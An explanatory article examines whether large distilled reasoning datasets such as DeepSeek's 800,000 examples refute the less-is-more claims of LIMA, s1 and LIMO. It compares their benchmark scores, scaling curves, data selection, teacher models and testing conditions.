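# Do large reasoning datasets refute the claim that less is more in fine-tuning?

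## What is the dispute about small and large reasoning datasets?

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing language model further, so that it reproduces given answers to given questions. Since early 2025 it has been a common way to produce reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before their final answer. Researchers disagree about how many examples this takes. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported strong scores in competition mathematics after fine-tuning on about a thousand worked solutions. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used about 800,000 examples for a family of models it released in the same period. The OpenThoughts project, described in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), built datasets of up to 1.2 million examples.

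Models trained on the larger sets have scored higher on hard mathematics problems. This seems to contradict the less-is-more claim that about a thousand well-chosen examples work as well as far larger sets, or better. Whether the result contradicts the claim depends on what the claim means and what the tests can measure.

### From pre-training to distillation

Developers first pre-train a language model by running trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a network and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. Everything developers do to the model afterwards is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form of post-training, works the same way as pre-training but uses far less text. Developers supply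 questions with the desired answers and adjust the weights to make each token of those answers more probable.

An epoch is one complete pass through the dataset. Developers who work with small datasets usually run several epochs, so the number of examples alone doesn't determine the amount of training. For example, Ye and colleagues trained on 800 examples for 15 epochs in batches of 64, adjusting the weights once per batch. The run's update budget, meaning its total number of adjustments, was just under 190.

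For a reasoning model, the answer in each example includes a reasoning trace, the written working that precedes the final result. A trace may run to thousands of tokens and often contains false starts, checks and changes of approach. People seldom write traces by hand. Experimenters usually use distillation, which here means fine-tuning one model (the student) on traces written by another (the teacher). They collect questions, send them to the teacher, discard some of the traces and answers it returns, and fine-tune the student on the rest. Muennighoff and colleagues used Google's Gemini Flash Thinking as the teacher, and DeepSeek used its own reasoning model, R1.

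With distillation, the size of a dataset depends largely on budget, because a teacher model can keep producing traces as long as someone pays for the computing. Guha and colleagues found that they could enlarge a source of questions at least sixteenfold by sampling multiple answers to each question, so a million examples may contain far fewer than a million different problems.

### Benchmarks and data-scaling curves

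Four benchmarks recur throughout this literature. AIME24 is the 2024 edition of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students with 30 problems a year, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. MATH500 has 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty. GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, on which experts with PhDs in the relevant field scored 69.7%. LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems ordered by date, so testers can score a model on problems from a chosen period, such as June 2024 to January 2025.

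The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. Some studies also report pass@k, the share it solves at least once in k attempts.

These tests differ in how much room they leave for improvement. Both s1 and LIMO started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Muennighoff and colleagues report that this model solved 84% of MATH500 and 26.7% of AIME24 before any training on reasoning data, so no dataset could add more than 16 points on MATH500. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates one model from another. AIME leaves plenty of room, but it has so few problems that each is worth 3.3 points.

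Researchers measure the effect of extra data by plotting a data-scaling curve. They fix a starting model and a training recipe, fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each of several datasets of increasing size, and plot benchmark score against number of examples. The horizontal axis is normally logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal ratios. Guha and colleagues ran most of their experiments on 31,600 examples because that number is midway between 10,000 and 100,000 on such an axis.

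A straight line on this plot has the form

score = a + b · log₁₀(N),

where N is the number of examples and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase brings. Take b = 5 as an invented illustration. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples adds 5 points for 9,000 new examples. Going from 100,000 to 1,000,000 also adds 5 points, but for 900,000 new examples. Someone who asks what the next thousand examples are worth will call this a plateau, and someone who asks what the next tenfold increase is worth will call it steady growth. "Diminishing returns", a phrase common in this debate, is true of the line on either description.

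### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

The slogan "less is more" is older than reasoning models. It comes from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper about chat assistants. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model, which had only been pre-trained, on 1,000 prompts and responses. Of these, 750 came from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers then compared the model's responses to 300 test prompts with those of other systems. The workers tended to prefer its responses to those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, and in 43% of cases judged them equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model.

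Zhou and colleagues offered an explanation they named the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training mainly selects the format in which the model expresses them. If so, they reasoned, a rather small set of examples should suffice. They also trained a smaller LLaMa model on increasingly large samples of filtered Stack Exchange answers and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 6. A sixteenfold increase in data left the grade roughly unchanged. That range is modest by later standards, since going from a thousand examples to a million is a thousandfold increase.

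The same kind of fine-tuning can appear complete by one measure, such as a grade for helpfulness, and incomplete by another. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy answered 14.7% of the test problems correctly and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But GPT-4o, comparing the two sets of responses side by side, preferred the LIMA copy's on 84.4% of the problems. With mathematics data, formatting errors fell sharply within the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the dataset grew into the thousands. The experiment used older models and short solutions, so it does not settle anything about long reasoning traces.

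In early 2025, the two reasoning papers applied LIMA's idea to mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that pre-training had already exposed their starting model to large amounts of reasoning, and that fine-tuning on 1,000 traces "just activates it". Ye and colleagues hypothesized that a few carefully constructed demonstrations can bring out sophisticated reasoning in a domain that pre-training has thoroughly covered. They set two conditions, that the model already has the relevant knowledge and that the demonstrations lead it to reason at length when it answers. Bringing out an ability that a model already has, rather than giving it a new one, is called elicitation.

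LIMA's work on chat started from a model that had only been pre-trained, whereas the later work on mathematics started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained. Some of the ability that the reasoning papers describe as already in the model may come from that post-training. LIMO also exists in two versions. According to its code repository, GAIR's *LIMO* (2025), the first version, with 817 examples, came out in February 2025, and a revised version with a new dataset and model followed that July. Their scores differ, and later writers cite both.

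### Four claims under one slogan

Part of the disagreement arises because the superficial alignment hypothesis has no precise definition, as Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) observe in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. A model can need little data to do well on a task, as the hypothesis's supporters point out, and still need much more before its performance stops improving, as its critics point out.

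The less-is-more claim has the same trouble. People who use the slogan may be asserting any of four things:

- The large-gain claim: about a thousand good examples raise a model's reasoning scores a great deal.
- The no-further-gain claim: beyond about a thousand, more examples add little or nothing.
- The harm claim: training on a much larger set gives a worse model than training on the small one.
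- The latent-ability claim: the reasoning ability was in the model before fine-tuning, and the examples only elicited it.

All four claims have some basis in the original papers. Both s1 and LIMO report a large gain. s1 also reports that its full pool of 59,000 examples brought no substantial improvement over the chosen 1,000, and LIMO describes an "early plateau effect" beyond 800. The harm claim draws on LIMO's comparisons with two outside datasets of 100,000 examples or more, which both produced lower scores than LIMO's 800 examples. The latent-ability claim applies the superficial alignment hypothesis to reasoning.

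Results from large datasets can refute some of these claims but not others. For example, a model might score 20 on a hard test before fine-tuning, 55 after a thousand examples and 70 after a million. The no-further-gain claim would then be false for that model and test, and the harm claim would be false at least for that dataset. The large-gain claim would still stand, because the first thousand examples raised the score by 35 points, and someone with a small budget could sensibly stop there. The latent-ability claim would need a separate argument, since the extra 15 points might be new ability or a fuller elicitation of existing ability.

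The words "well-chosen" also matter here. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the LIMO line of work as a test of whether data selection can substitute for volume. A thousand selected examples may match a hundred thousand unselected ones, and a hundred thousand selected ones may still beat both. Quality and quantity are especially easy to confuse when testing the harm claim. If the larger set has easier questions or a weaker teacher, a lower score may be due to the poorer examples rather than their number.

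### Three readings of the gap

There are three main ways to interpret the higher scores of models trained on large datasets, and each implies a different result when a dataset grows from 1,000 to 1,000,000 examples of similar quality. The plateau reading is that the score stops rising after about a thousand examples, and that the higher scores elsewhere come from something other than quantity, such as a better teacher. The early-point reading is that a thousand examples produce a large first gain, and that the score keeps rising as more are added. The benchmark reading is that the score appears to plateau because the tests are too easy, too small or too narrow to show further gains.

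| Reading | Easy test, such as MATH500 | Hard test, such as AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Flat after about 1,000 examples | Flat after about 1,000, with many problems still unsolved |
| Early-point | A small rise that ends near the maximum | A clear rise with each tenfold increase |
| Benchmark | Flat, because almost no room is left | A rise if the test has enough problems and covers enough ground; otherwise flat or erratic |

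A flat score on an easy test is therefore weak evidence, since all three readings allow for it. Hard tests are more informative. If the score on a hard test stays level while the dataset grows tenfold three times, and it is well below the maximum and based on enough problems to rule out chance, that supports the plateau reading and counts strongly against the early-point reading. A rise would have the opposite effect if the experimenters changed only the number of examples. That is seldom the case, because a bigger dataset often comes with a different teacher, different questions and more training updates.

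The early-point and benchmark readings are harder to tell apart, and they can both be right. Both imply that the model kept improving after the first thousand examples, but they differ on whether the tests in the original papers could have detected it. If accuracy on AIME24 keeps rising as examples are added, the small-set studies stopped too early. If it looks flat on AIME24 and rises only on larger tests or in subjects such as programming, the problem was the choice of test.

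## What did s1 and LIMO show about data quantity?

s1 and LIMO both give good support to the claim that fine-tuning on a small dataset can produce a large gain. The claim that more data adds no further gain rests mainly on two experiments. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on the whole pool they had drawn s1's thousand examples from, and Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five models on sets of 400 to 2,000 examples. Neither experiment is precise enough to establish a plateau, and LIMO's scores on AIME24 look more like a rising curve.

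### Choosing s1's thousand questions

Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, most of them in competition mathematics, and had Gemini write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They then filtered the pool in three stages, which they called quality, difficulty and diversity.

The quality stage removed questions for which the Gemini request had failed and questions with damaged formatting, such as references to missing images. That left 51,581 questions. The researchers took 384 of their final 1,000 directly from the trusted sources in this pool.

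To filter for difficulty, s1 ran two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on every question and discarded any that either model solved, which left 24,496. The larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was also the one s1 later fine-tuned, so most of the final set consists of questions that model got wrong before fine-tuning.

To make the dataset diverse, s1 used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to sort the questions by subject. s1 then repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew one question from it, favoring longer traces, until there were 1,000 questions across 50 subjects. This dataset is called s1K.

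Fine-tuning on s1K ran for five epochs in batches of 16, for a total of 315 weight updates. It took about 7 H100-hours, equivalent to running one Nvidia H100 chip for 7 hours.

The paper also introduced budget forcing, a way to control how long the trained model reasons. If the model tries to stop reasoning too early, the software blocks the end marker and inserts the word "Wait", and the model usually goes on to check or extend its work. If the reasoning runs too long, the software inserts the end marker itself. Forcing longer reasoning raised s1's AIME24 score from 50% to about 57%, which is why later writers quote both numbers. Budget forcing is applied when the model answers and doesn't change the training data, so the 50% score is the one to use when comparing datasets.

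### The test with all 59,000 examples

Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on the full pool to see what they had lost by discarding data. They also fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples picked at random, without selecting for difficulty or diversity.

| Fine-tuning data | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1K (1,000 selected) | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
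| Full pool (59,000) | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Training on the full pool gave almost the same results as training on s1K. With 59 times as much data, the model solved one more problem out of 30 on AIME24, one fewer out of 500 on MATH500, and one more out of 198 on GPQA Diamond.

Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that there was no substantial gain. These scores fit that conclusion, but a test of 30 problems can't show that the true gain is small. The researchers estimated the uncertainty with a paired bootstrap, repeatedly drawing random samples of the test problems, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the difference between the two models. For AIME24, the 95% interval for the full pool's advantage over s1K runs from -13.3 to +20.0 points, so the larger dataset might have made the model worse by four problems in 30 or better by six.

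At the previous section's invented slope of 5 points for each tenfold increase in data, going from 1,000 to 59,000 examples (about 1.8 tenfold increases) would add roughly 9 points. That gain is well inside the interval, and so is a gain of zero. The AIME24 result therefore fits the plateau reading and a fairly steep version of the early-point reading equally well. MATH500 has a much narrower margin of error, but s1K's 93% left little room for a gain.

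This comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of quantity, because the 1,000 examples in s1K are harder and more varied than the average example in the pool. The random thousand is a better baseline because it should have about the same mix of easy and hard questions as the pool. Scores with the full pool were higher than with the random thousand by 16.6 points on AIME24, 2.2 on MATH500 and 6.1 on GPQA Diamond. The AIME24 gain is five problems, so chance may explain some of it, but scores rose on all three tests. The full run probably also made more training updates, since it took 394 H100-hours, 56 times as many as training on s1K. With that reservation, s1's results suggest that more data of the same average quality helps.

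Careful selection achieved most of the full pool's improvement with far less training. Compared with the random thousand, s1K raised the AIME24 score by 13.3 points and the full pool raised it by 16.6. Selecting only the longest traces, or only for diversity, gave significantly worse results than combining the three criteria. This is good evidence that selection can replace volume, at least up to 59,000 examples from this pool, but it doesn't show what a larger selected set would do. The researchers' filters had left more than 24,000 questions that neither Qwen model could solve. Training a model on 10,000 of those, chosen in the same way as s1K, would have tested the claim of no further gain much more directly.

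With scores this close, someone with a limited training budget would easily choose 7 H100-hours over 394. But this saves compute only during fine-tuning. Gemini had already written traces for the whole pool before the selection began, and the two Qwen models had attempted the questions too.

### How LIMO selected its examples

LIMO's selection started from a far larger pool. For the first version, Ye and colleagues chose 817 problems from tens of millions, and their model scored 57.1% on AIME24 and 94.8% on MATH500. In an update to the code repository that February, they reported 44.6% on AIME25, the following year's competition, and called it competitive with models trained on 800,000 examples. The revised version, with 800 examples, reached 63.3% on AIME24 and 95.6% on MATH500.

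For the revised version, Ye and colleagues first ran a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on the pool and removed every problem it solved within four attempts. They then had a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, attempt each remaining problem 32 times, and kept only the 2,125 problems it solved one to three times. These were nearly too hard for the stronger model, but its correct attempts showed that they could be solved.

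They then collected several solutions to each problem from three reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, the same distilled 32B model, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. A formula scored each trace on four features:

- its length, with a weight of 30%
- words that signal checking, such as "verify", with a weight of 20%
- tentative words, such as "perhaps", with a weight of 25%
- connecting words, such as "therefore", with a weight of 25%

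The researchers measured word counts relative to text length. They kept the best-scoring trace for each problem, ranked the problems by that score, and took the top 800.

So in LIMO's case a "well-chosen" trace is a long one in which the writer often hedges, checks and draws inferences. This measure of quality is crude, but it seems useful. In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues took 500 of the questions, each with several correct solutions, and sorted the solutions into five levels by score. Models trained on higher-scoring solutions did better with each level up, although the questions and the number of examples stayed the same.

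Finding the 800 examples also took a pool of tens of millions of problems and many attempts by capable models to solve them. One of those models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, belongs to the family that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples. Ye and colleagues used it to judge which problems were hard and to write some of the candidate solutions, so LIMO depended in part on a product of the large-dataset approach. This doesn't undermine the finding that 800 examples were enough to train the student, but it means that the size of the final dataset is a poor guide to how much data and computing went into making it.

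### LIMO against two larger datasets

The harm claim is based on comparisons in which Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on two public datasets. One was a random sample of 100,000 examples from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions. The other was OpenThoughts-114K, an early release from the OpenThoughts project. The last column shows the average score on ten tests, mostly in mathematics.

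| Fine-tuning data | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| NuminaMath (100,000) | 6.5 | 59.2 | 25.8 | 32.3 |
| OpenThoughts (114,000) | 50.2 | 80.6 | 42.9 | 58.3 |
| LIMO (800) | 63.3 | 95.6 | 70.7 | 78.1 |

LIMO's abstract compares its scores with the 6.5% and 59.2% of "previous fine-tuned models", which are the NuminaMath figures. This is the less informative of the two comparisons because the datasets contain different kinds of solutions. NuminaMath's are short and go fairly directly to the answer, whereas LIMO's are full reasoning traces. Training on NuminaMath left the model worse than it was before any fine-tuning, and the number of examples is unlikely to explain that. More likely, the model learned to answer briefly and so left out the working it needs on hard problems. Ye and colleagues themselves blame "uncurated reasoning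 chains". The experiment therefore shows that the kind of solution matters a great deal, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the number of examples.

OpenThoughts-114K is a fairer comparison because DeepSeek-R1 generated its traces. According to Guha and colleagues, the dataset has 89,000 mathematics questions, 20,000 in programming, 4,000 in science and 1,000 puzzles, and its makers removed traces with wrong answers. The mathematics portion alone is more than a hundred times the size of LIMO. The questions differ, however, because LIMO's passed a strict difficulty filter. Ye and colleagues suggest that "unfocused problem selection" weakened the larger dataset's results.

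Some of the scores in this comparison are also odd. The model trained on OpenThoughts gained almost 34 points on AIME24 but fell from 56.7 to 39.0 on a test of elementary-school mathematics. It reached only 80.6 on MATH500, which is easier than AIME24. Guha and colleagues report that DeepSeek's much smaller 7B distilled model scored 88.0 on MATH500 and 51.3 on AIME24, where the two models are about level. A difference in how the testers extracted or graded the answers could produce this pattern, and so could something in the training run. It would therefore be risky to attribute the 20-point difference in the average to harm from the extra data.

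Testing conditions vary between laboratories. LIMO reports that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 16.5 on AIME24 before fine-tuning, while s1 reports 26.7 for the same weights. Given this 10-point gap, comparing s1's 50.0 after fine-tuning with LIMO's 63.3 is weak evidence of which dataset is better.

A smaller experiment by Ye and colleagues is better evidence for careful selection. They assembled three sets of 500 problems at increasing levels of difficulty, had DeepSeek-R1 solve them, and fine-tuned the usual model on each set. The model trained on the hardest set, which consisted of AIME problems, scored 51.5 on AIME24, about 16 points more than the model trained on the easiest set. It also slightly exceeded the 50.2 from OpenThoughts-114K, with the same teacher and starting model and less than half a percent of the examples. The match extended to MATH500, where this model scored 91.2, but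 it may not extend to other subjects, because practising on old AIME papers is an obvious advantage in an AIME test.

None of this shows that a large dataset is harmful in itself. Showing that would require evidence that adding more examples of the same quality to LIMO's dataset lowers the score. The closest experiment is LIMO's test of different set sizes, in which the score on the harder benchmark went up as the set grew.

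### LIMO's own scaling curve

Ye and colleagues ranked the 2,125 problems in their pool by the score of each problem's best trace. They fine-tuned on the top 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000, using the same recipe every time.

| Examples | AIME24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| 400 | 57.5 | 94.8 |
| 800 | 63.3 | 95.6 |
| 1,200 | 64.2 | 95.4 |
| 1,600 | slightly below 69.6 | close to 95.8 |
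| 2,000 | 69.6 | 95.8 |

The first 400 examples added 41 points on AIME24, most of the total gain, which strongly supports the large-gain claim. The evidence for the early plateau that Ye and colleagues describe is the step from 800 to 1,200 examples, which added only 0.9 points on AIME24 and lowered the MATH500 score by 0.2. They sampled four answers to each of the 30 AIME24 problems, 120 in all, so 0.9 points is about one extra correct answer.

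However, the AIME24 score rose another 5.4 points between 1,200 and 2,000 examples. Most of that rise came by 1,600, since the researchers describe the improvement from 1,600 to 2,000 as minimal. The best model in the experiment was trained on the most data.

Equal steps in the number of examples also make the curve look flatter than it is. Going from 400 to 800 examples doubles the dataset, but going from 800 to 1,200 enlarges it by only half. The first doubling added 5.8 points. Going from 800 to 2,000, about one and a third doublings, added 6.3 points, or 4.8 per doubling. The curve is close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Only MATH500 leveled off, at around 95%, where there was almost no room left to improve.

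This rise could understate or overstate the benefit of adding data. The researchers added examples in order of quality score, so each larger set contained traces that their own formula rated lower. If the formula is good, the curve understates what extra examples of equal quality would bring. But they trained for the same number of epochs on each set, so the number of updates grew from about 94 with 400 examples to about 470 with 2,000, and some of the gain may come from the additional training.

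Here too, the difference of 6.3 points could be due to chance. It is much smaller than the width of the s1 interval, which shows how far apart two models can score on these 30 problems by luck. The revision of LIMO replaced examples and reduced the dataset from 817 to 800, and the AIME24 score rose by 6.2 points. That improvement is about as large as the one that came with increasing the number of examples by two and a half times.

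The slope in LIMO's data can't continue for long. At 4.8 points per doubling, the 59-fold increase that Muennighoff and colleagues tested would have added about 28 points, but the upper end of their interval is 20. The extra examples in the s1 pool were chosen less selectively, which may explain part of the shortfall. The curve may also flatten somewhere above 2,000 examples, though LIMO's pool was too small to show where.

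### The same questions with a different teacher

Soon after s1 appeared, its developers released s1.1. They kept the 1,000 questions of s1K and replaced Gemini's reasoning traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1. The reported AIME25 score rose from 26.7 for s1 to 60.0 for s1.1.

The number of examples and the questions were the same, so neither can explain the change. The teacher differed, and with it the length, style and accuracy of the traces. AIME25 is as small a test as AIME24, so the true improvement could be well below 33 points. Even so, the measured gain is far larger than the 3.3 points on AIME24 that Muennighoff and colleagues got from the other 58,000 examples in their pool.

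The choice of teacher also affects which small dataset is a suitable baseline. A large dataset with R1 traces could beat the original s1 simply because R1 was the better teacher. Guha and colleagues plotted their own datasets against s1.1 and LIMO, two small curated datasets that both include traces from R1.

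## What did DeepSeek's 800,000-sample distillation show?

DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models on about 800,000 examples. Its 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME24, about 16 points above s1. That gap is weaker evidence against the less-is-more claim than it looks, because DeepSeek varied the student model but not the size of the dataset. A later table in the s1 paper also reports only 58.3% for the same student.

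### How DeepSeek made the dataset

DeepSeek built the dataset to train R1 and then reused it for the smaller models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the process, and the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), gives the details.

The process depends on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training makes attempts that earn a reward more likely. DeepSeek first applied it to V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters. The training rewarded correct answers in the required format and included no worked examples. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To get better traces, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base:

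1. It collected thousands of prompts, had R1-Zero write several traces for each, kept the readable ones with correct answers, and had another model tidy them up. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on these examples.
2. It trained that model by reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training favored those with a higher reward than the group's average. An extra reward discouraged the mixing of languages.
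3. It had the resulting checkpoint answer a large set of reasoning prompts several times each and kept only the correct responses, a method called rejection sampling. Fixed rules checked some of the answers, and DeepSeek-V3 compared others with a reference answer.
4. It removed traces that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 examples remained.
5. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing, translation and factual questions, partly from the data it had used to fine-tune V3. Some of these include a generated trace, and simple ones such as greetings do not.

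DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set and ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which produced R1. The reasoning traces in the set therefore came from an earlier checkpoint, while the R1 traces in s1.1 and LIMO came from the finished model, which may have been a slightly better teacher.

| Subject | Examples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Programming | 211,129 | 7,436 |
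| Science and technology | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 |

Only about 627,000 of the 800,000 samples are reasoning examples, and about half of the total is mathematics. The general examples are 22% of the set but only 6% of its tokens, because they are short. DeepSeek's statistics count examples, and it sampled several responses to each prompt, so the number of different questions is probably smaller.

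Generating the traces was cheap once DeepSeek had a teacher model. The company reports that creating its fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU hours, or about $10,000, compared with 101,000 GPU hours for training R1-Zero.

### The six students

DeepSeek fine-tuned each student for two to three epochs in batches of 64, which is between 25,000 and 38,000 weight updates, compared with 315 for s1. It did not then train the students with reinforcement learning, although it expected this to improve them substantially.

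| Starting model | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

Student models trained on the same dataset scored from 28.9 to 72.6 on AIME24, so the choice of student matters a great deal. The 32B student scored 17.1 points higher than the 7B student on AIME24, but only 1.5 points higher on MATH500, which is close to saturation.

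DeepSeek took its mathematics examples only from competitions held before 2023 and filtered out text that overlapped with the tests, so the fine-tuning data probably didn't include the AIME24 problems. DeepSeek concedes that its filter can't catch paraphrased problems, and it had no control over the data Alibaba and Meta used to pre-train the base models.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

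DeepSeek also tested whether a 32B model could do as well without a teacher. It trained Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. At each step the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, so it made over five million attempts in total.

| 32B model | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
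| Distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

DeepSeek concluded that distilling a stronger model into a small one works better than large-scale reinforcement learning on the small model, and takes far less compute. Both approaches started from the same weights, so the comparison is good evidence for the value of a strong teacher, but it shows little about how many of the teacher's traces a student needs. Without budget forcing, s1 scored 50.0 on AIME24, 92.6 on MATH500 and 56.6 on GPQA Diamond, slightly above the reinforcement-learning model on all three. s1 started from the Instruct version of Qwen2.5-32B, which may have helped, but a thousand traces seem to have been enough to match the reinforcement-learning model.

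### The distilled 32B model beside s1

In their main results, Muennighoff and colleagues compared s1's best scores with budget forcing to DeepSeek's published scores for the distilled model.

| Model | Examples | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Distilled 32B | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Difference | | 15.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

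Going from 1,000 to 800,000 examples is an 800-fold increase, or about 9.6 doublings. The 15.9-point difference on AIME24 averages about 1.7 points per doubling. The difference on MATH500 is only 1.3 points over the whole range.

The two models differ in much more than the number of examples, so the 1.7-point gap between them does not measure how performance scales with data.

The teacher is probably the most important difference. Muennighoff and colleagues measured Gemini, s1's teacher, at 60.0 on AIME24, while DeepSeek measured its own teacher, R1, at 79.8. That gap is larger than the one between the two students. s1 finished within one problem of Gemini, so a thousand examples may have been enough to learn most of what Gemini could teach it on this test. DeepSeek also kept only correct reasoning responses, whereas an automated grader judged 53.6% of the answers in s1K correct.

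The students also started from different checkpoints, with DeepSeek using the pre-trained Qwen2.5-32B rather than the Instruct version. A quarter of DeepSeek's examples covered programming, which none of the three tests measures. DeepSeek's run also made at least 80 times as many weight updates, so some of the gain could come from longer training.

The testing also differed, since DeepSeek averaged 64 answers to each AIME problem, while s1's score came from one answer to each. Budget forcing also narrowed the AIME24 gap, which is 22.6 points without it, or about 2.3 points per doubling of the training data.

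The distillation experiments in the *Nature* supplement compare students of different sizes and compare distillation with reinforcement learning, always with the full dataset. The supplement doesn't show how a student's performance changes with the number of examples, which DeepSeek could have measured by fine-tuning the same student on, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of them.

Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged that the distilled model was stronger than s1 and called it "an open question" whether 1,000 samples could achieve the same performance.

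### LIMO's reply and the second set of scores

Ye and colleagues gave a partial answer on February 18, 2025, when they reported that the first LIMO model had scored 44.6 on AIME25, a result they called competitive. AIME25 was a useful test because the competition had just taken place, the month after DeepSeek released its models.

An appendix to the s1 paper puts that score beside those of other models:

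| Model | Examples | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO, first version | 817 | 56.3 | 44.6 |
| s1, no budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| s1.1, no budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| Distilled 14B | 800,000 | 61.7 | 48.0 |
| Distilled 32B | 800,000 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 800,000 | 57.1 | 56.3 |

LIMO scored 5 points below the distilled 32B model on AIME25, a difference of one and a half problems. "Competitive" is a fair description, though all three distilled models scored higher. The s1.1 result is a better answer to the open question. That model was trained on 1,000 examples, using s1's questions with traces from R1, and it equaled the distilled 32B model on AIME25. Its score of 50.0 is lower than the 60.0 reported elsewhere. With the lower score, the gain from changing s1's teacher is 23 points instead of 33.

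The AIME24 column is harder to interpret. The distilled 32B model scores 58.3 here but 72.6 in DeepSeek's own results. That 14.3-point difference, for the same weights, is almost as large as the gap between DeepSeek's model and s1. Muennighoff and colleagues don't explain the change. They took their AIME25 scores from *AIME Preview*, a testing project by LIMO's research group that also covers AIME24, and the 58.3 may come from there too.

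*AIME Preview* averages its AIME25 scores over three temperatures, 0.0, 0.3 and 0.6. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at 0.0 it always picks the most probable one. DeepSeek found that reasoning models repeated themselves more and scored less consistently at 0.0, so it tested at 0.6. If the 58.3 includes answers at 0.0, it may understate what the distilled model can do.

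Muennighoff and colleagues found that scores can also change with the batch size used in testing, even at temperature 0.0 with a fixed random seed. Two answers might be identical for thousands of tokens, differ in one, and then reach different conclusions. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), which tests models including DeepSeek's 1.5B and 7B students, argues that minor variations in testing cause major fluctuations in reported scores.

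DeepSeek's 72.6 is probably the better estimate of the distilled model's ability on AIME24, since it averages 64 answers per problem at a suitable temperature. But s1.1 and LIMO would have to be tested the same way to show how far behind they are. On the other two tests, s1.1 without budget forcing scored about the same as the distilled model, with 94.4 against 94.3 on MATH500 and 60.6 against 62.1 on GPQA Diamond.

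### A tenth of the data

An open project called *Light R1* falls between these extremes. It used R1 to write the traces, filtered them for correctness and difficulty, and fine-tuned a 32B Qwen2.5 model on the remaining 76,000. *Light R1* reports scores of 69.0 on AIME24, 57.4 on AIME25 and 64.3 on GPQA Diamond for this model, and 72.6, 54.9 and 62.1 for DeepSeek's distilled 32B model. With less than a tenth of the examples, the *Light R1* model was slightly behind on one test and slightly ahead on two. The recipes differ here too, so this doesn't establish that performance plateaus between 76,000 and 800,000 examples, but it gives no sign that the extra examples were necessary.

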